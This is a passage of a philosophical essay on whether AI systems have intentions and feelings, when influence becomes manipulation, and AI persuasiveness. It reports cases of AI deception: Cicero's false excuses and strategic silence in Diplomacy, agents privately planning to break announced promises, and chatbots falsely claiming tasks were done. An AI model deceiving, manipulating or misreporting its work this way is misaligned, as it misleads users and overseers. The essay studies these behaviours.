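Whether an AI has intentions, whether it has feelings and whether it deserves blame are separate questions. Many people would answer all three at once by saying that the two car sellers differ because the woman has a mind and the AI does not. On this view, she wants the money, believes the buyer is desperate and may feel a little guilty about it, while the AI has only worked out a price. But someone may be sure that Cicero felt nothing when it attacked an ally and still think that it meant to attack.

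### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the heat. The design stance relies on what a thing was designed to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People normally predict one another this way, and they do the same with a chess computer when they expect it not to take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook.

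Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He anticipated the objection that this would include a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excluded the lectern because nobody needs to attribute beliefs to it to predict that it will stay put.

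He also denied that having beliefs is only a matter of how an observer sees things. Observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works doesn't depend on them. In his example, Martians who knew enough physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered shares by telephone, but they would miss that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and the market would have reacted in the same way.

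The intentional stance works fairly well for Cicero. An opponent who assumed that Cicero wanted supply centres, and that it expected some of its allies to cheat, would have predicted many of its moves. The stance works less well for its conversations, as when Cicero told Italy that it disliked a move Cicero itself had suggested. Dennett allowed for such cases. He thought that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Perhaps there is also no fact about what Cicero intended towards England in the North Sea, beyond the series of plans it computed.

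Functionalism holds that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. In an appendix to *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues point out that mammals and octopuses can both feel pain although their brains are very different, so a belief may not need a human brain either. Some functionalists think a disposition to act in the right ways is enough for having beliefs and desires, while others also require internal representations that have meaning and cause the behaviour.

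Park and colleagues explain Cicero's claim that it was on the phone with its girlfriend as an attempt to win by building trust. But imitation of human players explains the remark at least as well, since nothing in Cicero's planner dealt with absences.

Two thought experiments challenge the inference from behaviour to a mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols. The man passes out answers that read like a native speaker's but understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not know what he was saying. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain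 length. Block thought this machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it could talk like a person by looking up its replies.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. The thought experiment shows only that how a system produces its behaviour matters, and Dennett partly agreed. He imagined improving a thermostat until it could see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel. The more it could do, the fewer other jobs its internal states would suit, and the more sense it would make to call them beliefs about that room. Researchers can look for such states in a language model, and they have found internal representations of what a character believes, though these shift with irrelevant changes in wording. The evidence suggests that models have something like beliefs, though less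 stable than people's.

Searle's objection is harder to test, since he would have applied it to any program, whatever researchers found inside. Opinion on language models remains divided. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends the intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining what they do, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality people attribute to them. A car buyer negotiating with an AI has little reason to wait for the answer, because he would have to pay the agreed price whether or not the AI had intentions of its own.

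### Promising a plan that may not last

Even if an AI has intentions in Dennett's sense, they may not be the kind a promise requires. Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. He could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even knowing that he couldn't do both, but he could not rationally intend both. People settle on plans in advance to coordinate their actions over time and with other people, and they can't do this with plans that conflict.

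Intentions also have to last. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, describes this stability as a rational resistance to reconsidering. It is rational because people have limited time to think and others rely on what they have decided. Computer scientists applied the idea to the design of artificial agents. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, set out formal conditions for dropping a goal. In the simplest version, an agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved the goal or never can.

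Cicero met the demand for consistency better than the demand for stability. At any moment it had one set of planned orders, which could not both attack England and defend it. But it recalculated those orders whenever it sent or received a message. It slightly preferred moves that fitted its messages, which made its plans a little more stable, but a gain of about a tenth of an equal share of the score could be enough for it to break even a clear promise to an ally.

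Whether Cicero could promise sincerely depends on what a promise conveys. When Cicero wrote "I'm planning to support you," it was usually true. "I will support you" also suggests that the speaker won't reconsider each time a rival sends a message, and Cicero couldn't offer that assurance. Human players reconsider too, and every player knows that promises aren't binding. But a person who knows she changes her mind after every conversation can say so or decline to promise. Cicero could do neither, and its opponents in the league, who didn't know it was an AI, judged its promises as they would a person's.

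A promise can fail more completely when the speaker has no way to keep it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. The researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help. Without suitable tools or information about their own limits, four small open models made an empty promise, or falsely claimed to have done the job, in 45.9% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies. Telling the small models when they would run cut their failures nearly in half. An investigator can tell that such a promise is empty by checking the chatbot's settings, without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything.

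Other models seem to plan their broken promises. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played six economic games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made its choice. In a game where diners choose a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it had written in its private plan that it would. In a game about volunteering, only 4.5% of its departures were in its plan. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another.

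These written plans are closer to an intention to mislead than anything in Cicero. But Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan is also generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the choice. The plans were not always selfish. Copies of Meta's Llama announced expensive meals and then nearly all ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. The study had no human players, and people who knew that announcements carried no penalty might also have ignored them.

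*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, assigned announcements to nine models instead of letting them write their own. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models gave no sign in their reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because the models did not write the promises, and a person who inherited a colleague's promise might also overlook it.

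### Deception with and without intent

On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Park and colleagues require only a systematic pattern of causing false beliefs, because they do not want philosophical debates to delay protection against real harm. The drawback is that their definition covers cases as different as a chatbot that repeats a myth about cracking knuckles because the myth was in its training text and a program that invents a rival buyer.

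*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition but divides the cases by how far the system was pursuing a goal. Suppose a model says a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. It may have lacked information and produced a plausible sentence, learned that people reward agreement, or had an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The user who buys the pills is equally badly off in each case, but the remedies differ, because better training on facts would do little about a system that misleads people to reach a goal. The paper allows false promises only at the goal-directed end of its scale. This seems too narrow, because nothing indicates that the promises made by the reminder chatbots served any goal.

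In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept intention in the definition but defined both intention and belief by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the idea with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if the attacker stays away. Whether or not it is attacked, it also gets 1 point for retreating if it is weak or standing its ground if it is strong.

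The defender's best policy is always to stand its ground, and the attacker's best reply is to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender then scores 2 by standing its ground and would score 1 by retreating. The attacker has a false belief, because it acts as though the weak defender were strong and would have acted differently if it had seen the weakness. The definition's test for whether the defender intended to keep the attacker away is what the defender would do if the attacker were certain to stay away regardless. A weak defender would then retreat and score 3, so it stands its ground in order to prevent the attack. Since the defender does not itself act as though it were strong, it has deceived the attacker by this definition, whether or not it is conscious.

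Surprisingly, Cicero's silence fits Ward and colleagues' definition of deception better than its false excuse about unread messages does. Cicero went quiet because its filter had predicted that honest messages would change the other player's moves and so hurt its position. If those moves had been certain to stay the same, the filter would have had no reason to block the messages. The silence was therefore intentional by their test, and it was deceptive if the other player went on believing that no attack was coming. The excuse was probably just what the language model had learned to write after a silence, regardless of what Cicero might gain from it. Park and colleagues could count both as deception.

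### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

The woman selling her car may lower the price because she feels sorry for the buyer. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is correctly identifying and understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Language models do well on tests of cognitive empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave standard psychological tests to several models and found that they scored well below people on affective empathy. But tests of affective empathy usually rely on people's reports of their own feelings, and a model's answer may only reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

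This combination has led to comparisons with psychopathy. The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* argues that AI systems, like psychopaths as most people imagine them, can recognise emotions, mimic empathy and use this ability to manipulate people. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, makes a more careful comparison between AI agents and people who lack remorse and empathy but are not impulsive and pursue their goals rationally. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, which research suggests help people judge right from wrong and act accordingly.

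The popular picture of a psychopath who reads people perfectly and feels nothing is probably too simple. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. Their own questionnaires suggest that trouble understanding one's own emotions partly explains these deficits. But *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* found no link between inmates' psychopathy scores and their ability to name emotions from photographs of eyes.

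People with psychopathy may also have more affective empathy than they normally use. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-imaging study in which adults watched clips of someone hurting another person's hand. When participants simply watched, brain activity in those with psychopathy overlapped less with their own response to real pain than it did in the others. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip felt. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels, but the result suggests that an instruction can bring out a response that doesn't arise on its own.

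An instruction cannot bring out feelings in a system that has none. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues against comparing language models to psychopaths on this ground, because a language model has no emotional machinery at all, while a psychopath's is blunted. Their goals also differ. A psychopath pursues his own interests, while an AI agent's goals come from its training and instructions and may include treating people well. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with its allies in Diplomacy even as its army grew, whether or not it felt anything for them.

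A lack of emotion doesn't reliably make people better schemers either. Nerantzi recounts the neurologist Antonio Damasio's study of Elliot, a businessman whose frontal lobe had been damaged by a brain tumour and surgery. Elliot became emotionally numb, but he also took foolish risks and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. Human planning seems to depend on feeling in ways that an AI's planning does not, so studies of people without much feeling are a poor guide to how an AI will behave.

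Affective empathy doesn't always help the other person either. People feel more for some than for others, and a seller who pities a friendly buyer may be hard on an awkward one. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, suggests that AI can express empathy without the same biases and might improve people's lives. But the expression itself may mislead. The woman may mean it when she tells the buyer she'd hate to see him stranded, but an AI that feels nothing and writes the same sentence has told him something false about itself, and he may trust it more as a result.

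### Who has wronged the buyer?

Suppose the AI falsely tells the buyer that someone else is coming at four o'clock, and he pays $300 more because of it. He loses as much as he would have lost to a human liar. But a loss doesn't always mean that someone has been wronged, since a storm can also cost a man $300. If the AI is not a moral agent, it can't have wronged the buyer either, so he has been wronged only if someone else is responsible.

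If the car's owner told the AI to invent a rival buyer, she has lied to the real buyer, just as she might have lied in a letter. If she only told it to get the best price, her responsibility depends on what she knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He does not want to harm anyone, yet he poisons the people inside intentionally. An owner who has seen her AI invent buyers before and uses it again is in much the same position. So is a developer who has seen it happen in tests and sells the system unchanged.

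Sometimes neither could have foreseen the lie. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does something that nobody intended or could predict, and it seems unfair to blame anyone. If the owner had hired a human salesman, the salesman could have been blamed. But the gap shrinks as researchers learn what AI systems tend to do. Once a team has measured how often chatbots promise reminders they cannot deliver, a company whose chatbot does this can hardly call the failure unforeseeable. It also seems reasonable to expect more care from someone who uses an agent that cannot itself be held responsible.

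Cicero's opponents risked only losing a game. But if anyone was responsible for their misjudging how firm its promises were, it was the researchers, who knew how easily its plans changed and had kept secret that it was an AI.

Whether an AI could itself deserve blame is a harder question. Nerantzi connects it to an old dispute about psychopaths. If moral responsibility requires moral emotions, and these require the capacity to feel, then an AI that feels nothing cannot be responsible, and the responsibility of psychopaths is in doubt too. If rational control of one's actions is enough, both might be responsible. She does not try to settle the matter. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, so anyone who excuses an AI for lacking guilt has to explain why psychopaths should not be excused too. One possible answer is that psychopaths can sometimes respond to another person's pain when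 they try.

Consciousness therefore matters less to the comparison than the original objection implied. The buyer's loss does not depend on it, and neither does deception as Park and colleagues or Ward and colleagues define the term. Even a sincere promise may need only a plan stable enough for others to rely on, and engineers could presumably build an AI that keeps to such a plan. Blame may depend on consciousness, and the truth of anything an AI says about its own feelings does depend on it.

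Whether an AI has feelings also affects what people owe it. A human negotiator can suffer from being lied to, and her opponent has reason to care about that. The Diplomacy players who knew they were facing an AI lied to Cicero more often than to one another. If Cicero felt nothing, those lies could not have made it suffer.

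## When does using insight into another mind become manipulation?

The woman selling her car has guessed that the buyer would pay $9,000. She can use the guess to hold out for a good price, or she can falsely tell him that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. Most people would call only the second manipulative. But people also manipulate one another with true statements, so lying cannot be the whole explanation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes.

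### Four accounts

An old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in the 1980s that coercion takes away people's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A subliminal advert would be a clear example if it worked as well as legend has it, because the viewer would buy a Coke without thinking about it. But most of the things people call manipulative don't bypass reason. Parents whose teenager nags them for a new phone, for example, can still think about the request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a looser version of the idea, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. That version covers some subtler tactics, but it also covers dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

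In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looked instead at the direction in which an influence pushes someone. He describes a person as having three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but calls it the most influential one.

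In Noggle's example, Jill worries that her employer may lay people off. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully into visiting his. Even if everything he says about her job is true, he has manipulated her, because he made something irrelevant weigh heavily in her decision.

Noggle's ideals are the influencer's own views about what the other person should believe, want and feel. He chose this to keep manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who sincerely says something false has not lied. An uncomfortable result is that a racist who sincerely tries to make others share his fears is not manipulating them, although Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. The philosopher Gillian Brock offered the counterexample of an advertiser who believes in her own emotional adverts,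 and Noggle replied that the advertiser does not manipulate anyone either.

Nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for this account, because they can work without tricking anyone. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to include them, arguing that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, so that trickery and pressure both lead people into mistakes.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat secrecy as essential to manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A shopping app would fit this definition if it detected that a customer gives in most easily after midnight and saved its offers until then. The customer might lose money, but Susser and his co-authors would consider the harm to her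 autonomy more serious.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She sees exactly what he is doing but still feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that if manipulation required secrecy, whether a car salesman manipulated a customer by appealing to her pride would, oddly, depend on whether she was alert enough to see through it.

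Carroll and colleagues defend something close to the secrecy requirement. When a person knows about an influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. But "coercion" seems too strong a word for the daughter's case, since she could have gone to New York and put up with the phone calls.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal any reasons that person may have to do so. Suppose a salesman says, "Imagine what your colleagues would think if they saw you in that car!" The customer may have excellent reasons to buy the car, but the salesman still manipulates her if he would have used the line whether or not it revealed any of them.

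Klenk's account counts a great deal of influence as manipulation, including parents getting a toddler into a coat by making it a game. Klenk accepts this, because he uses the word neutrally and suspects that such influence is often permissible. His wording also seems to cover a seller who tells customers only the truth, purely because the truth sells. The customers learn what they need to know, but the seller would switch to flattery if it worked better. "Manipulation" fairly describes a system that picks its messages by their results, though it sounds harsh for a seller who has said nothing false.

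Some philosophers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to find the feature of an influence that made someone complain and ask whether that feature is a problem.

### Merely as a means

None of these definitions fully explains what is wrong with manipulation. Immanuel Kant's ethics suggests that it is wrong because it uses a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because a car buyer also uses the seller as a means, and nobody objects to that. Kant's example was a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The lender agreed to a loan but could not have agreed to be deceived about repayment.

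The philosopher Claudia Mills held that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the target. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators use a person's reasoning for their own ends rather than disable it. Iago, for instance, needs Othello to weigh the evidence and draw conclusions from it.

Kind manipulation is a difficulty for this view. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend plays on her feelings to stop her from going back. The friend is serving her goal, not his own. Renzo would answer that the friend is still imposing that goal on her instead of leaving her free to choose. Many people would think the friend did the right thing, but that an honest way of doing it would have been better.

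The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a distinction that fits negotiation more closely. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he separated communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which each tries to get a result by influencing the other. People trying to reach an understanding must be ready to defend what they say as true, appropriate and sincere. Strategic action can be open, as when two people haggle or one threatens to walk away, or concealed, as when one only pretends to be seeking an understanding. Habermas classed manipulation as concealed strategic action.

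By this standard, the woman can bargain hard without manipulating the buyer, because he knows that she wants a high price. If she says "let's find a number that's fair to us both" while looking only for the most he will pay, she is pretending to want a fair price. People often have mixed motives, though, and she may want every dollar she can get and also want him to understand that the clutch is worn.

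### Poker, business and the law

Manipulation that would be wrong between friends may be acceptable in a game. A footballer who feints left and runs right has tricked the defender but done nothing wrong, not even a small wrong that the goal outweighs. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people, and these terms vary. Noggle similarly thinks that friends, unlike strangers, have an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other.

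In 1968 Albert Carr defended bluffing in business in the *Harvard Business Review* by comparing it to poker. According to extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he held that "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing a friend out of a good hand, and Carr thought most business bluffs deserved the same tolerance. He also argued that business people need such practices to survive or succeed. A teaching outline of the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, notes that survival and success are very different. A firm that will close unless it bluffs has a better excuse than one that wants a larger profit.

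Critics reply that poker players choose to sit down, know the rules and decide how much to stake. Many people affected by business, such as customers and employees, never agreed to a game. Theology of Work points out that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume everyone knows it may happen. It questions whether this was clear when the software entrepreneur Philippe Kahn bluffed a salesman from *Byte* magazine in the early 1980s. Kahn's company had almost no money, and he wanted to advertise on credit. By his own account, he filled the office with people pretending to be busy and let the salesman see a chart of planned adverts with *Byte* crossed out. The salesman probably expected a customer to exaggerate, but not to stage a scene in the office.

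The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone else while representing a client. According to the official comment, negotiators do not ordinarily treat estimates of value, or claims about what a party would accept, as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore say that her client won't take less than $9,000 when he would take $8,000. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when he knows that it would cost $20, an example the association's ethics committee gave in 2006.

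The rule works fairly well because negotiators rarely expect an opponent to reveal her limit, but they do rely on what she says about facts they can't check. Inventing a rival buyer probably breaks the rule. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else had offered a much higher rent. Even permitted bluffs depend on both sides knowing the convention, and a first-time car buyer may take "I can't go any lower" literally.

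A rule against lawyers knowingly making false statements doesn't easily cover an AI negotiator. If the AI invents a figure and a lawyer repeats it in good faith, she has not knowingly said anything false, although other rules require her to supervise the help she uses.

### Defining manipulation by a machine

Carroll and colleagues wanted a definition of manipulation that would cover AI systems whose designers never intended it. They identified four things the definition might include.

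"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has intent if it acts by reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect an objective. The paper stresses that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition the paper discusses, a system harms a person if that person would have been better off had the system not acted.

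Intent and harm are both difficult to handle in a definition of manipulation. A definition that leaves out intent will include a system that finds a harmful trick once while trying things at random. If the definition includes intent, someone has to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on how. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a news app changes what its readers believe, which is partly why they use it, but it is hard to say what they would have believed without it, let alone which of the changes were bad.

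Covertness is especially hard to define for AI. Once a swindler's victim learns his aims, little remains hidden. A chatbot's user may know that it is steering her toward a subscription and still not know how it chooses its words or what its training rewarded. Its developers may not fully know either. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance should count as covertness. They conclude that without an agreed definition or good measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally, and that precautions are probably justified.

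*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests another approach: attributing an intention to an AI based on what its designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. Using foreseeable effects resembles negligence, which does not require anyone to have meant harm. A company could then be at fault for a manipulative chatbot whether or not an AI can intend anything.

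### Four cases, two strategists

Barnhill's advice suggests a way to compare people with AI systems. We can take particular acts, identify what might be objectionable in each, and check whether that changes when an AI does the same thing. The table applies the four accounts to human strategists.

| What the person does | Bypasses reason? | Tricks someone into a faulty state? | Exploits a weakness covertly? | Careless about reasons? |
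|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises an ally support in Diplomacy while planning to attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses a buyer's limit and holds out for it | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Comforts a widow in order to sell her an expensive coffin | Partly | Depends on what the seller thinks she needs | Yes, if she does not see the motive | Yes, if anything that sold the coffin would do |
| Works out why a friend believes something false and puts her right | No | No | No | No |

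Suppose Austria promises to support Russia, and Russia leaves Warsaw undefended, as Austria had hoped. On three of the accounts, Austria has manipulated Russia, but few players would say that Austria has wronged Russia, since they all agreed to a game in which people lie. The same is true if Austria is an AI and the other players know that an AI may be playing. Cicero's opponents had agreed to face liars, but they had not knowingly agreed to face a machine in those games. They could complain about that secrecy even if Cicero had kept every promise. If Cicero meant a promise when it made it and only later changed its plan, the promise was not manipulation on Noggle's account, just as it would not be if an indecisive person had made it.

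The buyer pays $8,900 because he needs a car and the seller will not accept less, and both are true. An objection that she is taking advantage of his bad week would be about fairness, not manipulation. An AI seller that worked from the same conversation would be no more manipulative.

Now suppose the AI knew the buyer's limit because its owner had bought data showing that the buyer had looked up buses leaving at five in the morning. Unlike someone who lets slip that his car has died, the buyer can't see what he has given away. This makes the AI's influence more covert, but a human seller could buy the same data, so the objection is to where the information came from. A well-informed price also wouldn't be enough to meet the definition of manipulation that Susser and his co-authors use. The seller would have to exploit a weakness in how the buyer decides, for instance by waiting until he was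 exhausted to make a final offer.

A funeral director listens kindly to a widow for an hour and then recommends the oak coffin. On Noggle's account, he has manipulated her if he thinks pine would do just as well and is counting on her grief to make a cheap coffin feel disloyal, but not if he thinks oak is what she would want. He may be sincerely sorry for her in either case.

A companion chatbot might console the same widow every night and then suggest its premium plan. Noggle's test is harder to apply here because it depends on what the chatbot thinks would be best for her, and there may be no answer to that. Klenk's test is easier to apply because engineers could check how the company selected the consoling messages, and whether the chatbot would write different ones if these stopped producing subscriptions.

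Whether this counts as manipulation may depend on whether the strategist is a human or an AI. Pity might move the director to recommend the pine at the last moment. If the chatbot feels nothing, only its training and instructions can stop it, and its words of sympathy may mislead her even if it never sells her anything. But those restraints could be strict, and a chatbot that never sells to the recently bereaved would treat her better than a greedy director whose sympathy is real.

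A woman believes that a colleague ignored her on purpose. Her friend knows that the colleague had come straight from the hospital that morning. The friend expects her to bristle if he says she is being unfair, so he asks whether she has heard about the colleague's mother. This takes as much insight as the funeral director needs. He chooses his words for their effect on her, but that effect is to help her see a relevant fact. Noggle calls this kind of influence counselling, even when it works through feelings.

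An AI could ask the same question and help her just as much. Problems would start if its owner chose which false beliefs it corrected. A chatbot might correct users who think too badly of a sponsor's products but not those who think too well of them. Every correction would be true, but the false beliefs left uncorrected would all favor the sponsor. A friend paid by the sponsor could mislead her in the same way, but if she found out, she would at least know whom to be angry with.

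So when the facts are the same for an AI and a human, three of the four verdicts are also the same. The verdict in the comfort case differs only if the human seller has a sympathy that would restrain him. This is a narrower difference than "people persuade and machines manipulate". In practice, though, an AI may rarely be in the same position as a person.

### Is the insight itself neutral?

In all four cases the strategist had to work out what someone else believed or wanted. This supports the view that the inference is neutral and only its use is good or bad. A teacher has to see why a pupil thinks 0.15 is bigger than 0.2 before she can correct him. In a 2024 review of the implications of theory of mind in language models, Winnie Street found opportunities as well as risks. For example, a model that infers a user's goal can follow a vague request, and one that infers what a listener has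 not understood can explain it better.

People also need theory of mind to defend themselves against manipulation. A buyer who is told that another buyer is coming at four o'clock may ask what the seller wants him to believe and why she mentioned it now. An AI without this ability would be worse at protecting him from a liar.

The neutrality argument is right that theory of mind has good uses, but we cannot predict from this how a particular system will use it. Nguyen notes that people can also use theory of mind to deceive and exploit others. The main reply to the neutrality argument is that training determines how a system uses this ability. If developers reward a system for winning, and deception helps it win, training will favour deceptive uses of whatever insight the system has.

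Carroll and colleagues describe how researchers can look for this pressure with a causal influence diagram. It shows the system's decisions, the things in the world that they affect, and the result that the system's training rewards. If a path from a decision to the reward runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. For an AI seller, the path might be

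message → buyer's belief → price paid → reward

A tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises has a similar path:

exercise → pupil's belief → test result → reward

The tutor and the seller both have an incentive to change what people believe, so that incentive alone is not enough to identify a manipulator. A tutor without it would be useless, and pupils can consent to being influenced, since someone may ask for help because she wants to learn. The tutor's reward depends on the pupil coming to believe something true, at least if the test is a good one. The seller's reward is the same whether the buyer's belief is true or false, so training will tend to produce falsehoods wherever they sell better.

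Harmful uses of insight into another mind are not always more effective. In DeepMind's experiments with Diplomacy contracts, an agent tuned to beat opponents who punished cheats kept nearly all its agreements. How much training a system to win favours harmful uses depends on how often harm helps it win and whether it can foresee the consequences of getting caught. Carroll and colleagues add that a system has more chances to manipulate if it aims for rewards many steps ahead. A recommender system, for example, cannot get someone addicted in a single step.

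Cicero is a weaker example of this danger than it first appears. Carroll and colleagues mention Diplomacy as a game in which manipulation seems useful for winning, and Cicero's planner learned from games that rewarded success. But those games included no conversation, so Cicero was never rewarded for messages that helped it win. This may be one reason why it broke few promises and was not very persuasive.

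A chatbot can come under more direct pressure to manipulate, because many developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may teach a model to sound authoritative when it is wrong, since raters approve of a confident tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests website designs and keeps whichever ones get people to buy more. It might arrive at the same tricks a manipulative designer would use, without anyone having chosen them.

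Rewards can make people manipulative too. A company that pays its sales staff only by commission and dismisses the least successful every quarter will soon have a manipulative sales force, even if it hired nobody for being manipulative. Because the argument about training is about rewards, it also applies to human strategists who are rewarded in the same way. But developers have remedies that a sales manager lacks, such as penalising a system for influencing certain beliefs or moods, or having it plan as though its messages had no effect on them.

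Cicero's developers made a similar neutrality argument, writing that their method of steering messages could help teach a skill or commit fraud. Bakhtin and colleagues added that any manipulation by Cicero could concern only plans in a board game. They warned that making an AI follow people's intentions is undesirable when those intentions are harmful, and they wanted more research before anyone used such techniques in the real world. They mentioned two possible safeguards, tools for recognising machine-written text and laws that require bots to identify themselves in commerce and politics. Their experiment was neither commercial nor political, but it kept Cicero's identity secret, so it tested how well an AI can negotiate without such disclosure.

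## Are AI systems more persuasive or better bargainers than skilled people?

An AI that used the same methods as a human strategist would still be a different opponent if it used them much better. Cicero was less persuasive than the people it played, but it was built for one board game, while today's language models can argue about almost anything. Many studies have compared these models with ordinary online volunteers, but comparisons with people who persuade others in competitions or for a living are more informative.

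### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which human and AI persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. A computer paired participants at random with a human or with an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

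The researchers recruited three groups of strong human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

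| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

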